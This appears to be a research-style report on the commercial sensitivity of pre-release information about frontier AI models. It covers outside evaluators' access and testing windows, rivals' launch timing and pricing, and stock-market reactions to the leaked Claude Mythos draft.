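# How commercially sensitive is information about unreleased frontier AI models?

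## What counts as pre-release capability information, and who has it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. After training, staff test the model, adjust it and use it for their own work before the public gets access. During this period, the model is called an internal model. According to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025), the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months in this state. The time between a model's first use inside the company and its public release is the release lag.

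Developers show internal models to some outsiders and refuse others, and their reasons are not all commercial. A model that finds software flaws could help an attacker. Supervising outside testers also takes staff time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists this and leaks as the two main obstacles to wider access. The commercial argument is that rivals who learn what a developer is about to release can use the knowledge against it, and that news of an unreleased model can move listed companies' share prices.

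### Five things a developer may want to keep quiet

"Commercially sensitive" is a loose phrase, and people use it for secrets that have little in common. It helps to separate five of them.

- That the model exists. Sometimes the developer gives this away on purpose. In August 2025 the public already knew that OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, although its release was still months off.
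- How capable it is: its test scores, the jobs it can finish unaided, the dangerous things it could help someone do. Developers publish much of this on release day in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks.
- How the company uses it. Anthropic disclosed a good deal of this when it prepared to sell shares. As Rai reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company's internal use of its Claude models, valued at customer prices, passed its monthly personnel costs (leaving out stock awards) in April 2026 and grew more than 250-fold between January and September.
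- When it will come out, and at what price.
- How the company made it: the training data, the architecture, the computing power.

Pre-release capability information includes whether an unreleased model exists, what it can do, how the company uses it internally, and when and at what price the company plans to release it. How the company made the model and the model's weights are a different kind of secret. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief with enough hardware could use them to run the model.

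Kinds of pre-release information differ mainly in how long they stay sensitive. A test score or launch date stops being secret on release day, when the developer announces it. A training method keeps its value long after that, because customers can use a model for years without learning how to build one, and a rival who gets the method can copy it. Charnock and colleagues argue that a full account of training data would expose curation methods that competitors could replicate. Anthropic seems to draw a similar distinction. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information, and both concern how Anthropic makes its models.

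Access that lets outsiders measure a model's capability can also reveal the developer's methods, and deeper access reveals more. Evaluators with black-box access can send prompts and read the answers, so they learn that the model exists and what it can do, but little about its internals. Grey-box access can include the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, from which a skilled evaluator can work out architectural details such as the width of the model's internal layers. White-box access includes the model's internal activations and the signals used in training, and Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attackers used this sort of access to recover parameters. A developer worried about its methods can therefore let outsiders measure capability if it chooses the interface carefully. Those outsiders will still learn what the model can do, so a commercial objection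 to revealing capability has to be justified separately from concerns about methods.

### Who knows before release

Of the groups that may have pre-release information, staff are by far the largest that anyone has counted. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which cites the company's registration statement. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*, which cites two unnamed Financial Times sources. These totals are only upper bounds on the number of employees who work with unreleased models, since many in sales or finance may never do so.

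The next group is investors and cloud partners, some of which also compete with the developers they support. Google develops the Gemini models, which compete directly with Claude, but it is also one of Anthropic's top shareholders and main suppliers of computing power. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* puts Anthropic's spending commitment to Google at about $114.5 billion. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and rents it computing power. It is also a new strategic partner of OpenAI and the source of $50 billion of OpenAI's $110 billion funding round, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* also lists SpaceX, whose AI division makes the competing Grok models, among the companies with large Anthropic contracts.

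A supplier that must have the hardware ready will usually know something about how much computing a customer wants and when. But none of this proves that anyone at Google or SpaceX sees a Claude model early. A company can rent out a data centre without learning what the tenant does in it, and contracts may restrict who sees whatever it does learn.

At least one investor has had hands-on access to an unreleased model. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, and its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, spent several weeks testing successive versions of GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of public statements about outside testing. Microsoft also sells cloud computing to Anthropic.

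Contractors are harder to count. Some write and grade training examples, and others work on stock-market listings. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names outside law firms and banks such as Goldman Sachs, whose job includes checking what the company tells investors. Some people at these firms may well have heard about forthcoming models. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 and OpenAI plans to list in 2027, according to the Turkish broadcaster NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). Before Anthropic listed, a leak about a Claude model could affect stock-market investors only through their shares in other companies, but now it can also affect Anthropic's own shareholders.

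Early-access customers are businesses that get a model for commercial purposes before its general release. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the prominent recent case, though its purpose is defensive. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for cybersecurity work and withheld it from everyone else because of its capabilities, according to *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* in Financial Express. People in those organisations who worked with the model knew its abilities first-hand months before any comparable model went on general sale.

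Government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have also tested models before release. In June 2026 a White House executive order set up a voluntary preview that lets the US government see models above a classified threshold before any other trusted partner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this arrangement with the European Union's AI Office, which can demand documents and run evaluations under published law. RUSI adds that developers hesitate to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, a concern separate from competition.

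Outside safety researchers are the smallest group with a published headcount. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave company laptops, office space and access to internal tools to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic has 5,300 staff. According to UA.News's *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is the only organisation in the top tier of a three-tier system, while the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the bottom tier and does narrow reviews. On 16 November OpenAI followed with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six has access to unreleased models for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short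 of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

### What outside safety researchers ask for

Outside researchers ask for two kinds of access, which people often treat as one. One is access to test a model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour before the company relies on it or sells it. The other is access to use a model as the developer's own staff do, to write code, run experiments and think through problems.

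Researchers who study a model want a version without its safety filters, the means to fine-tune it (train it further on data of their choosing), and sometimes a view of its internals. Those who use a model as a research tool want to run the best available system at high volume, with few false refusals, at a price a nonprofit can pay. With either kind of access, the researcher learns that the model exists and roughly how good it is. Neither requires the developer to disclose a launch date or price, though a tester who receives a near-final version can guess that the launch is close.

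Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who must wait for release test the commercial product, whose guardrails can hide what the underlying model can do and whose rate limits can leave too few runs for sound statistics. Their findings also arrive after the company has decided whether to release the model. An unreleased model can also do harm inside the company, where staff may give it access to code and to the systems that train its successors before any outsider has examined it.

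The argument for letting outsiders use unreleased models is newer. In 2026, some safety researchers argued that trusted outsiders should get the best internal models at about the same time as employees. They reasoned that AI models increasingly speed up research, including safety research, and that a large part of safety work happens outside the developers and will continue to. If insiders have much better tools, outside auditors and researchers fall behind what they are meant to check, most of all when progress is fastest.

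Delaney and Acharya cite METR's 2025 estimate that the length of software task a model can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a model three months newer handles tasks about 1.3 times as long, and one six months newer about 1.8 times as long. If the doubling time shrinks to four months, those ratios rise to 1.7 and 2.8. Researchers can tolerate a 1.3-fold gap, which is one reason the lag drew few complaints while releases were frequent and each was a small step. Concern about the lag rests mostly on the prospect that progress will accelerate and, even more, that companies will never release some models. Delaney and Acharya argue that a company with a system that speeds up its own research has little reason to sell the same advantage to competitors.

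It is unsettled whether a developer could keep its largest models for itself and still grow. Developers depend on selling access, so a company that stopped releasing better models might soon stop growing. But it could keep improving and selling smaller models. The developer of Mythos Preview, a strong model, withheld it from general sale, but did so on security grounds and still gave paying partners access.

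Even after release, insiders can still have advantages over outsiders because of safety filters that block legitimate research, high prices, usage limits, and the custom training that staff can apply to their own tools. Fully equal access would require addressing these too, but they matter less for commercial secrecy because the model is already public.

### How long outside testers have had

Testing has mostly come at the very end of the release lag. The compilation of testing timelines covers models up to April 2026 and includes only cases where someone published a duration, so it may not represent the industry. An AI model gathered the data and a person spot-checked it. The compilation agrees with Charnock and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the two overlap. The third column below is calculated from the dates.

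| Model and release | Outside tester | First access before release | Time spent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | not stated | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | not stated | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | not stated | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 28 days | three weeks |
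| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | under a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 11 days | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | not stated | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | not stated | 8 days |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show compliance with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Among the dated cases since the start of 2025, only GPT-5 meets that standard, and only if one counts from METR's first access to launch day. Short windows can limit evaluations. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

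The same dates limit the commercial exposure from this kind of testing, because a tester who first sees a model a week or four weeks before launch cannot tip off a rival any earlier. The arrangements of autumn 2026 weaken this limit. METR's six people at Anthropic work inside the company, with tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors, so they could learn of a model soon after it becomes available internally, months before the public does.

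## How a rival could use advance knowledge of an unreleased model

Developers have cited competition as a reason for secrecy several times, mostly to protect knowledge of how they build models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4's capabilities at length but omits the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power, the make-up of the training data and the training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. It also said that it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. So even for its methods, which stay valuable for longer than a launch date, OpenAI treated competition as a reason to limit who received the information, while still planning to share some of it.

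In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals. The length of the embargo is a rough guide to how long DeepMind expects a research finding to be useful to competitors. Scientists also said that DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models performing worse, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Those results are closer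 to pre-release capability information, because they concern how good a model is. But DeepMind may have been as worried about customers and press coverage as about rivals.

Some companies also keep tools to themselves so that competitors can't use them. Delaney and Acharya give the example of a coding assistant that Google trained on its proprietary data and reserves for its own engineers. This is a reason not to sell a model, but it has little bearing on whether a safety researcher may test one, since the researcher doesn't hand the tool to a competitor.

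Developers seem to have rarely, if ever, said publicly that they refuse safety researchers because rivals might learn their launch plans. Outsiders have guessed at other reasons. The forum post *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers* suggests that a company doesn't want headlines about researchers getting its model to do frightening things, and it accepts that some kinds of deep access could amount to leaking the weights. It also mentions a theory, which its author doubts, that companies withhold access so that safety researchers will want to work for them. It doesn't mention launch timing or strategy. Because there are few official statements to examine, the commercial argument about timing has to rest on how the harm would come about.

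### Launching first, or on the same day

A rival that learns a launch date can release its own model on the same day or just before. The developer then has to share the press coverage and the customers who like to try new models. To do this, the rival must know the date to within a week or so and already have a model nearly ready, since training and testing a frontier model takes more than a few weeks.

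The clearest known case of a developer acting on advance knowledge is the launch of ChatGPT. In 2022 OpenAI staff had two overlapping chat assistant projects, and officials had at one point considered a March 2023 launch. In mid-November 2022 they heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman told staff to get a competing product out as quickly as possible, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, bases this account on unnamed people familiar with the events.

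OpenAI had apparently heard only that Anthropic had a chatbot project, which was enough to act on because its own staff were already building one. The harm to Anthropic is harder to judge. Anthropic had trained the first Claude in early 2022 and held it back for safety research. It launched Claude a few months after ChatGPT and then spent about three years catching up. It's not clear that Anthropic would have launched first without the rumour, and a good part of OpenAI's lead must have come from the product itself. ChatGPT also arrived when no comparable product was popular, so launching first could make a company well known in a way that releasing the next upgrade first can't.

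A more recent episode had smaller stakes. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. Mint, citing The Verge, reported in *OpenAI's ‘code red’ response to Gemini-3 could arrive next week* that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the date up to 9 December. The model came out on 11 December. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told reporters the release was not a direct result of the code red. If The Verge was right, OpenAI brought the launch forward by three weeks at most. The episode involved no leak, since Gemini 3 Pro was already public, but it gives some idea of what a company can do with a few weeks' warning.

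Three pairs of launches in 2026 came close enough together to raise the question of advance knowledge:

- On 5 February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* described the OpenAI announcement as timed to coincide with Anthropic's.
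- In July OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general release on a Thursday. Elon Musk then said that SpaceX's AI division would release Grok 4.5 on the Wednesday, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Returns To The Ring As Anthropic’s Cheaper AI Raises The Stakes*.
- On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna around an hour later, as Willison (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, and a new price war*, recorded.

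Advance knowledge is certain only in the July case, where OpenAI had published the date itself. The motive is still a guess, since Musk gave good feedback from test customers as his reason. For September, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* (Riley, 2026) presents OpenAI's launch as a reply to Anthropic's. An hour is too short to prepare the launch of two models, so if OpenAI was replying, it knew beforehand. The order of events doesn't show whether it knew.

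Chance could explain some of these same-day launches. If each company launched something twice a month on random working days, they would launch on the same day between one and two times in nine months, on average. Launches minutes apart, as in February, look more deliberate, unless both companies favour the same hour of the day. Even if the timing was deliberate, it doesn't show which company rescheduled or how it learned of the other's plans.

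Companies also release models soon after each other without secret information. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week after Anthropic's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told Reuters that after any Anthropic release people bet on OpenAI to follow soon, and vice versa. A rival with a finished model can hold it until the other company launches and be only hours behind a rival that knew the date in advance.

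### Moving researchers to a problem someone has solved

Research groups spend much of their time on approaches that fail. If a group learns that a competitor's model can do something new, it can move people and computing power onto that problem with more confidence that it can be solved. The group needs enough detail about the new capability to believe it exists. A hint about how the developer achieved it would help more, while the launch date hardly matters.

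Companies do redirect effort in this way. Around late 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. When Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, took off in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own, Codex. The Indian Express reported both moves. OpenAI's code red was a faster change of the same kind. Altman's memo postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents so that staff could improve ChatGPT. The code red and the shift to Codex, and probably Anthropic's move to reasoning models, were responses to products already on sale.

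A rival that hears of a capability four weeks before release can finish its own version at most about four weeks earlier than if it had waited for the announcement. The gain is likely to be smaller, because managers will hesitate to reassign a team based on a second-hand description when they could soon try the model themselves. Leaks about routine upgrades help even less, since every competitor already assumes that the next Claude will write better code than the last one.

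The limit doesn't apply when the developer has no plans to release the model. If a company keeps a system to itself because it speeds up the company's own research, a leak could be the only way rivals ever learn of it, and they could gain many months. They could also gain months from a leak about a model that the company keeps internal for half a year.

### Prices and contracts

A rival that knows the price of a coming model can undercut it from the first day. The launches of 22 September resemble such a case but may not be one. Anthropic charged $4 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5, down from $5 and $25 for its predecessor, according to Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*. OpenAI then charged the same prices for GPT-5.6 Sol. An hour later, it launched GPT-6 Sol at half those prices.

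Neither company needed secret information to do this. Anthropic could read GPT-5.6 Sol's price on OpenAI's website. OpenAI attributed its price cut to cheaper ways of running the models, and both companies were under pressure from low-cost competitors, many of them Chinese, as NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Release Cheaper AI Models Days After Calling For 'Slowdown'* (2026) reported. OpenAI could also have set its price that morning. A price list takes minutes to change, so a company that waits to see the other's price loses perhaps a day of sales.

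Advance knowledge can do more serious harm when a rival uses it to sell long contracts. A salesperson who knows a competitor will launch a better and cheaper model in three weeks can press a large customer to sign for a year now, with a discount that looks generous today but will look ordinary next month. The new model's developer then loses that customer for the length of the contract, long after the launch is public. The salesperson needs to know the launch date, the price and roughly how good the model is. Documented examples are hard to find, partly because such deals are private, but this is the most plausible way for knowledge of a launch to cause a lasting commercial loss.

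### Staff and investors

Companies compete for engineers and capital as well as customers. Good news about an unreleased model mostly helps its own developer, which can show the model to candidates and investors in confidence. A rival gains more from bad news, such as a delay, a disappointing training run or a safety problem the developer can't fix, because it can use the news to recruit the developer's wavering staff and to win over funds that are deciding where to invest.

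OpenAI's chief revenue officer wrote to staff in April 2026 arguing that Anthropic overstated its revenue, partly to reassure people demoralised by Anthropic's growth. While the two companies were preparing to list on the stock market, executives at each pressed their advisers for insight into the other's plans, and some banks working for both put up internal barriers between their teams. Both details come from the same Reuters story, and neither concerns an unreleased model. But they show that each company tries to find out what the other is doing, and that advisers take the risk of leaks seriously.

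Safety researchers look for problems with unreleased models. A developer that calls their findings commercially sensitive may be worried about competitors or about embarrassment. Keeping the findings confidential until the model's release would address the worry about competitors, but publishing them afterwards would still embarrass the developer.

### Customers who wait

A developer can also lose sales without any rival acting, because some customers will put off buying the present model if they hear that a better one is coming. Business writers call this the Osborne effect, after a maker of portable computers that announced its next machines in 1983 before it could ship them and went bankrupt that year. Historians dispute how much the announcement contributed to the bankruptcy.

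AI models are less exposed than computers to customers delaying purchases. A customer who pays by the token isn't stuck with an old machine and can often switch to the new model by changing a line of code, so there is little reason to hold off. Large jobs that aren't urgent are an exception. At the prices Willison lists, ten billion output tokens cost $12,000 on GPT-5.6 Luna and $5,000 on GPT-6 Luna. A customer who had known about the new model two weeks ahead would have saved $7,000 by waiting, and OpenAI would have lost that revenue but saved some computing costs. Buyers of yearly subscriptions might hesitate too.

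This loss is large only if the news reaches customers in general, as it would through a press leak but not if one researcher told one competitor.

### Race models

A small body of theory covers what happens when competitors know each other's capabilities. It measures danger to everybody and leaves out the developer's profits, so it can't be used to estimate how much a leak costs the company. It is relevant to the related claim that leaks about capability would make companies more reckless.

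*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

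The paper then works out, for three states of knowledge, the equilibrium in which no team would gain by changing only its own safety level.

- No team knows any capability, even its own. All teams choose *s* = μ/(*en*).
- Each team knows only its own capability *x*. It chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weak teams take the most risk.
- Everyone knows everything. Only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters, and the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*. At that level the runner-up no longer gains by cutting its own precautions to catch up.

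In each case safety can't go above 1. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity *e* | Capability range μ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. Whether shared knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on the enmity between teams and how much skill counts. When each team knows only its own skill, a reckless winner appears only if every team is weak, which is rare when skill counts for a lot (large μ). When teams know each other's skill, a reckless winner appears whenever the top two are close, which is more common. But when enmity is low and skill counts for little, the race is safer if teams can see each other's skill.

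Armstrong and colleagues' result depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins, which means a tiny cut in safety can decide a race between two close teams. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption. It models two states racing for a dangerous military technology, where the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. If the performance scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability e^(*mk*₁)/(e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 each state has an even chance of winning, and as *m* grows the race approaches the one that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

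With this change, shared knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when races are very decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this happens above *m* = 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Below that level, close rivals who see each other's progress still cut corners, but distant rivals who see the gap relax, and the second effect is larger. Their historical example of close rivals is from October 1957, when the Soviet Union publicly showed a small lead by launching a satellite. The United States, which already had a programme, put its own satellite up four months later.

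Selling AI models looks like a race of low decisiveness. The lead changes hands often, customers buy from several companies at once, and a company that loses one launch can try again within months. If that's right, rivals who learn each other's capabilities shouldn't become much more reckless, and some may become less so. A race to automate AI research could be different, because a system that helps build its successor might turn a small lead into a large one. The argument for secrecy is stronger there. Both papers' race models also assume that everyone learns everything at the same moment, so neither covers a leak that tells one company about one other.

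### Why some firms announce early

Many firms announce products before they are ready, because advance knowledge can help a firm as well as harm it. When customers wait for a coming product, a company with a strong product already on sale loses sales, but a company without one benefits because those customers would otherwise have bought from a competitor. So early announcements suit challengers better than leaders. A firm may also announce early to attract staff and investors, give partners time to prepare, or persuade competitors that they cannot win.

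Emery-Xu and colleagues describe that last motive among states, noting that the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of the early 1950s could serve to deter potential rivals. But demonstrating a capability may also provoke more competition, and claiming one without proof can be worse. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American planners, who already believed they were behind, built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

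A firm that announces a model early chooses when to do so and what to reveal. A leak takes that choice away, which is a loss to the firm even if the same information would have done no harm on another day. The size of the loss depends on how often the firm would otherwise have stayed silent, and AI developers quite often talk about models before releasing them.

### What a rival would most want to know

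Of the four kinds of pre-release capability information, what the model can do is the most valuable to a rival, if the ability is new. Only this kind can change months of research, and a rival that learns it late can't make up the time. The ChatGPT episode fits this better than it first seems to, because OpenAI learned from the rumour that someone else thought a chatbot was worth launching, and that mattered more than any date.

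Information about internal use is the next most valuable, mainly because, if a model were greatly speeding up its developer's research, rivals would want to know by how much so they could decide what to spend on the same thing. The release date and price are useful to sales teams and launch planners, but they lose their value on release day, apart from their effect on any long contract signed before then. Knowing only that the model exists is usually the least valuable, because competitors already assume that each of them has a better model in testing.

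The most useful fact about a routine upgrade is its release date, since everyone can guess roughly what the model will do. Knowing the date gives a rival a few days of publicity or a head start on a few contracts. An outside tester who sees such a model two weeks before launch learns little that a competitor could use, but would learn something much more valuable from a model with a new kind of ability that the company means to keep for itself.

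## How news of unreleased models has moved share prices and bond yields

The commercial argument concerns investors as well as competitors. It holds that news of an unreleased model can move the shares of listed companies, so a leak would hurt investors or let someone profit at their expense. These companies are usually the developers' partners and investors, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia. Share prices have moved at least once after a leak about a model that Anthropic had not yet announced, but whether the law would call such news "material" is a separate question.

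### The Claude Mythos leak

On the evening of Thursday 26 March 2026, after US markets had closed, Fortune published a story about a model called Claude Mythos. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog had been in a publicly searchable data store. The blog software made uploaded files public unless staff changed a setting. Two security researchers, one at the firm LayerX and one at the University of Cambridge, had each found the material. Anthropic closed the store after Fortune alerted it, and blamed human error.

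Many of the files were old banners and logos, but one was a draft announcement, laid out as a web page with a publication date. In it Anthropic wrote that it had finished training Mythos, by far the most powerful model it had ever developed. Mythos belonged to a new tier called Capybara, above the Opus models that had been Anthropic's best, and scored much higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic also wrote that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", and that it foreshadowed models able to exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. It therefore planned to release Mythos first to organisations that could use it to harden their own code. The model would cost more than Opus and wasn't ready for general release.

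The draft revealed that the model existed, roughly what it could do and how Anthropic meant to release it. Anthropic then confirmed the main points, and a spokesperson told Fortune that early-access customers were already testing the model and that the company considered it "a step change". Investors who sold on Friday morning were acting on confirmed news, so their selling is better evidence of how such news affects prices than a reaction to a rumour would be.

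Shares in cybersecurity companies fell as soon as trading opened, but the published figures differ considerably because reporters took them at different times of day. At 15:15 GMT, less than two hours into trading, CrowdStrike was down 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5%, Zscaler 5.6% and Tenable 8.3%, according to Sharecast's *US cybersecurity stocks slide on leaked details of new Anthropic AI model* (2026). Reuters' *Les valeurs de la cybersécurité chutent après la publication d'un rapport* reported larger falls, also during the session, of 7.4% for CrowdStrike, 8.1% for Palo Alto Networks and 8.7% for Zscaler.

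Closing figures are harder to find. VPNCentral's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Global X Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that holds many of these companies, fell 4.5% to its lowest close since November 2023. It also reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler each fell more than 5%, and Cloudflare 3.4%. If the company figures are also from the close, the shares had recovered some of the morning's losses.

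The wider market also fell that day, with the S&P 500 down 1.7% and the Nasdaq composite down 2.1% as investors worried about oil supplies during the Iran war, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/27/2026* (2026). The fund fell about 2.4 percentage points more than the Nasdaq, leaving that gap to be explained by the leak and anything else specific to cybersecurity. Software shares tend to swing more than the index, so the leak's effect may be smaller than that.

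Several analysts thought that investors had misread the news. Piper Sandler called the falls puzzling, given that Anthropic was working with security vendors, Reuters reported. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reported that the investment bank Stephens thought "cyber capabilities" in the draft meant the ability to carry out attacks, which would give companies more reason to buy protection. Another bank, Berenberg, estimated that tools that help programmers write safer code compete with about 1.2% of the cybersecurity market, according to Sharecast. Berenberg thought the news was bad for companies that find and manage known flaws, such as Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7, but that the sell-off in the rest of the sector was harsh.

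Share prices only loosely followed Berenberg's distinction. Tenable fell furthest in Sharecast's figures, but Reuters reported that Rapid7 fell 6.7%, less than Zscaler, which Berenberg did not list among the exposed companies. Investors seem to have sold shares across the sector before working out which companies were exposed.

### Larger falls after public announcements

Five weeks earlier, on Friday 20 February, Anthropic announced a limited research preview of Claude Code Security, a feature that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. CrowdStrike closed nearly 8% down, Okta more than 9% and Cloudflare 8%, while Palo Alto Networks lost 1.5%, according to Stocktwits' *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall*. The wider market rose, with the S&P 500 up 0.7% and the Nasdaq up 0.9%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 2/20/2026*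 (2026). On Monday, CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler fell around 11%, Tom Quinn reported, citing Reuters. If CrowdStrike's Monday loss lasted until the close, its shares fell about 18% in two trading days.

On Tuesday 7 April Anthropic officially announced Mythos, under the name Claude Mythos Preview, together with its defensive-access programme, Project Glasswing. The sharpest share-price falls came on Thursday 9 April. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* gives closing losses of 11.4% for Zscaler, 7.5% for CrowdStrike and 3.9% for Palo Alto Networks. Software companies with growing security businesses also fell, including Snowflake by 11.8% and Cloudflare by 8.6%. Cloudflare lost more than 13% the next day, according to Benzinga (2026). The main indexes rose that Thursday, so a general slump can't explain that day's losses. The two-day delay leaves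 some doubt about the cause, although CRN cites reports from Reuters and Barron's that attributed the selling to the announcement.

| Falls on | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks | Zscaler | Cloudflare | Wider market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February, close (Stocktwits) | nearly 8% | 1.5% | not given | 8% | Nasdaq up 0.9% |
| 23 February, time not stated (Quinn) | about 11% | 5% | about 11% | not given | not given |
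| 27 March, 15:15 GMT (Sharecast) | 5.4% | 5.5% | 5.6% | not given | not given |
| 27 March, during trading (Reuters) | 7.4% | 8.1% | 8.7% | not given | not given |
| 27 March, probably close (VPNCentral) | over 5% | over 5% | over 5% | 3.4% | Nasdaq down 2.1% |
| 9 April, close (CRN) | 7.5% | 3.9% | 11.4% | 8.6% | indexes up |

Only the March episode involved secret information, and it had the smallest effect on most of these companies' share prices after adjusting for the wider market. In February and April, Anthropic chose the day and wording of its announcements, and investors still sold. A developer can hardly argue that news about its models must stay secret because it upsets shareholders in other companies when its own announcements upset them more. A leak does take the timing out of the developer's hands, and it could let someone trade before everybody else knows.

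The share price falls also cost Anthropic nothing directly, because CrowdStrike's shareholders bore the loss. The falls could have hurt Anthropic indirectly by discouraging CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which it wanted as partners in Glasswing, but both companies joined within two weeks of the leak.

### Whether the shares recovered

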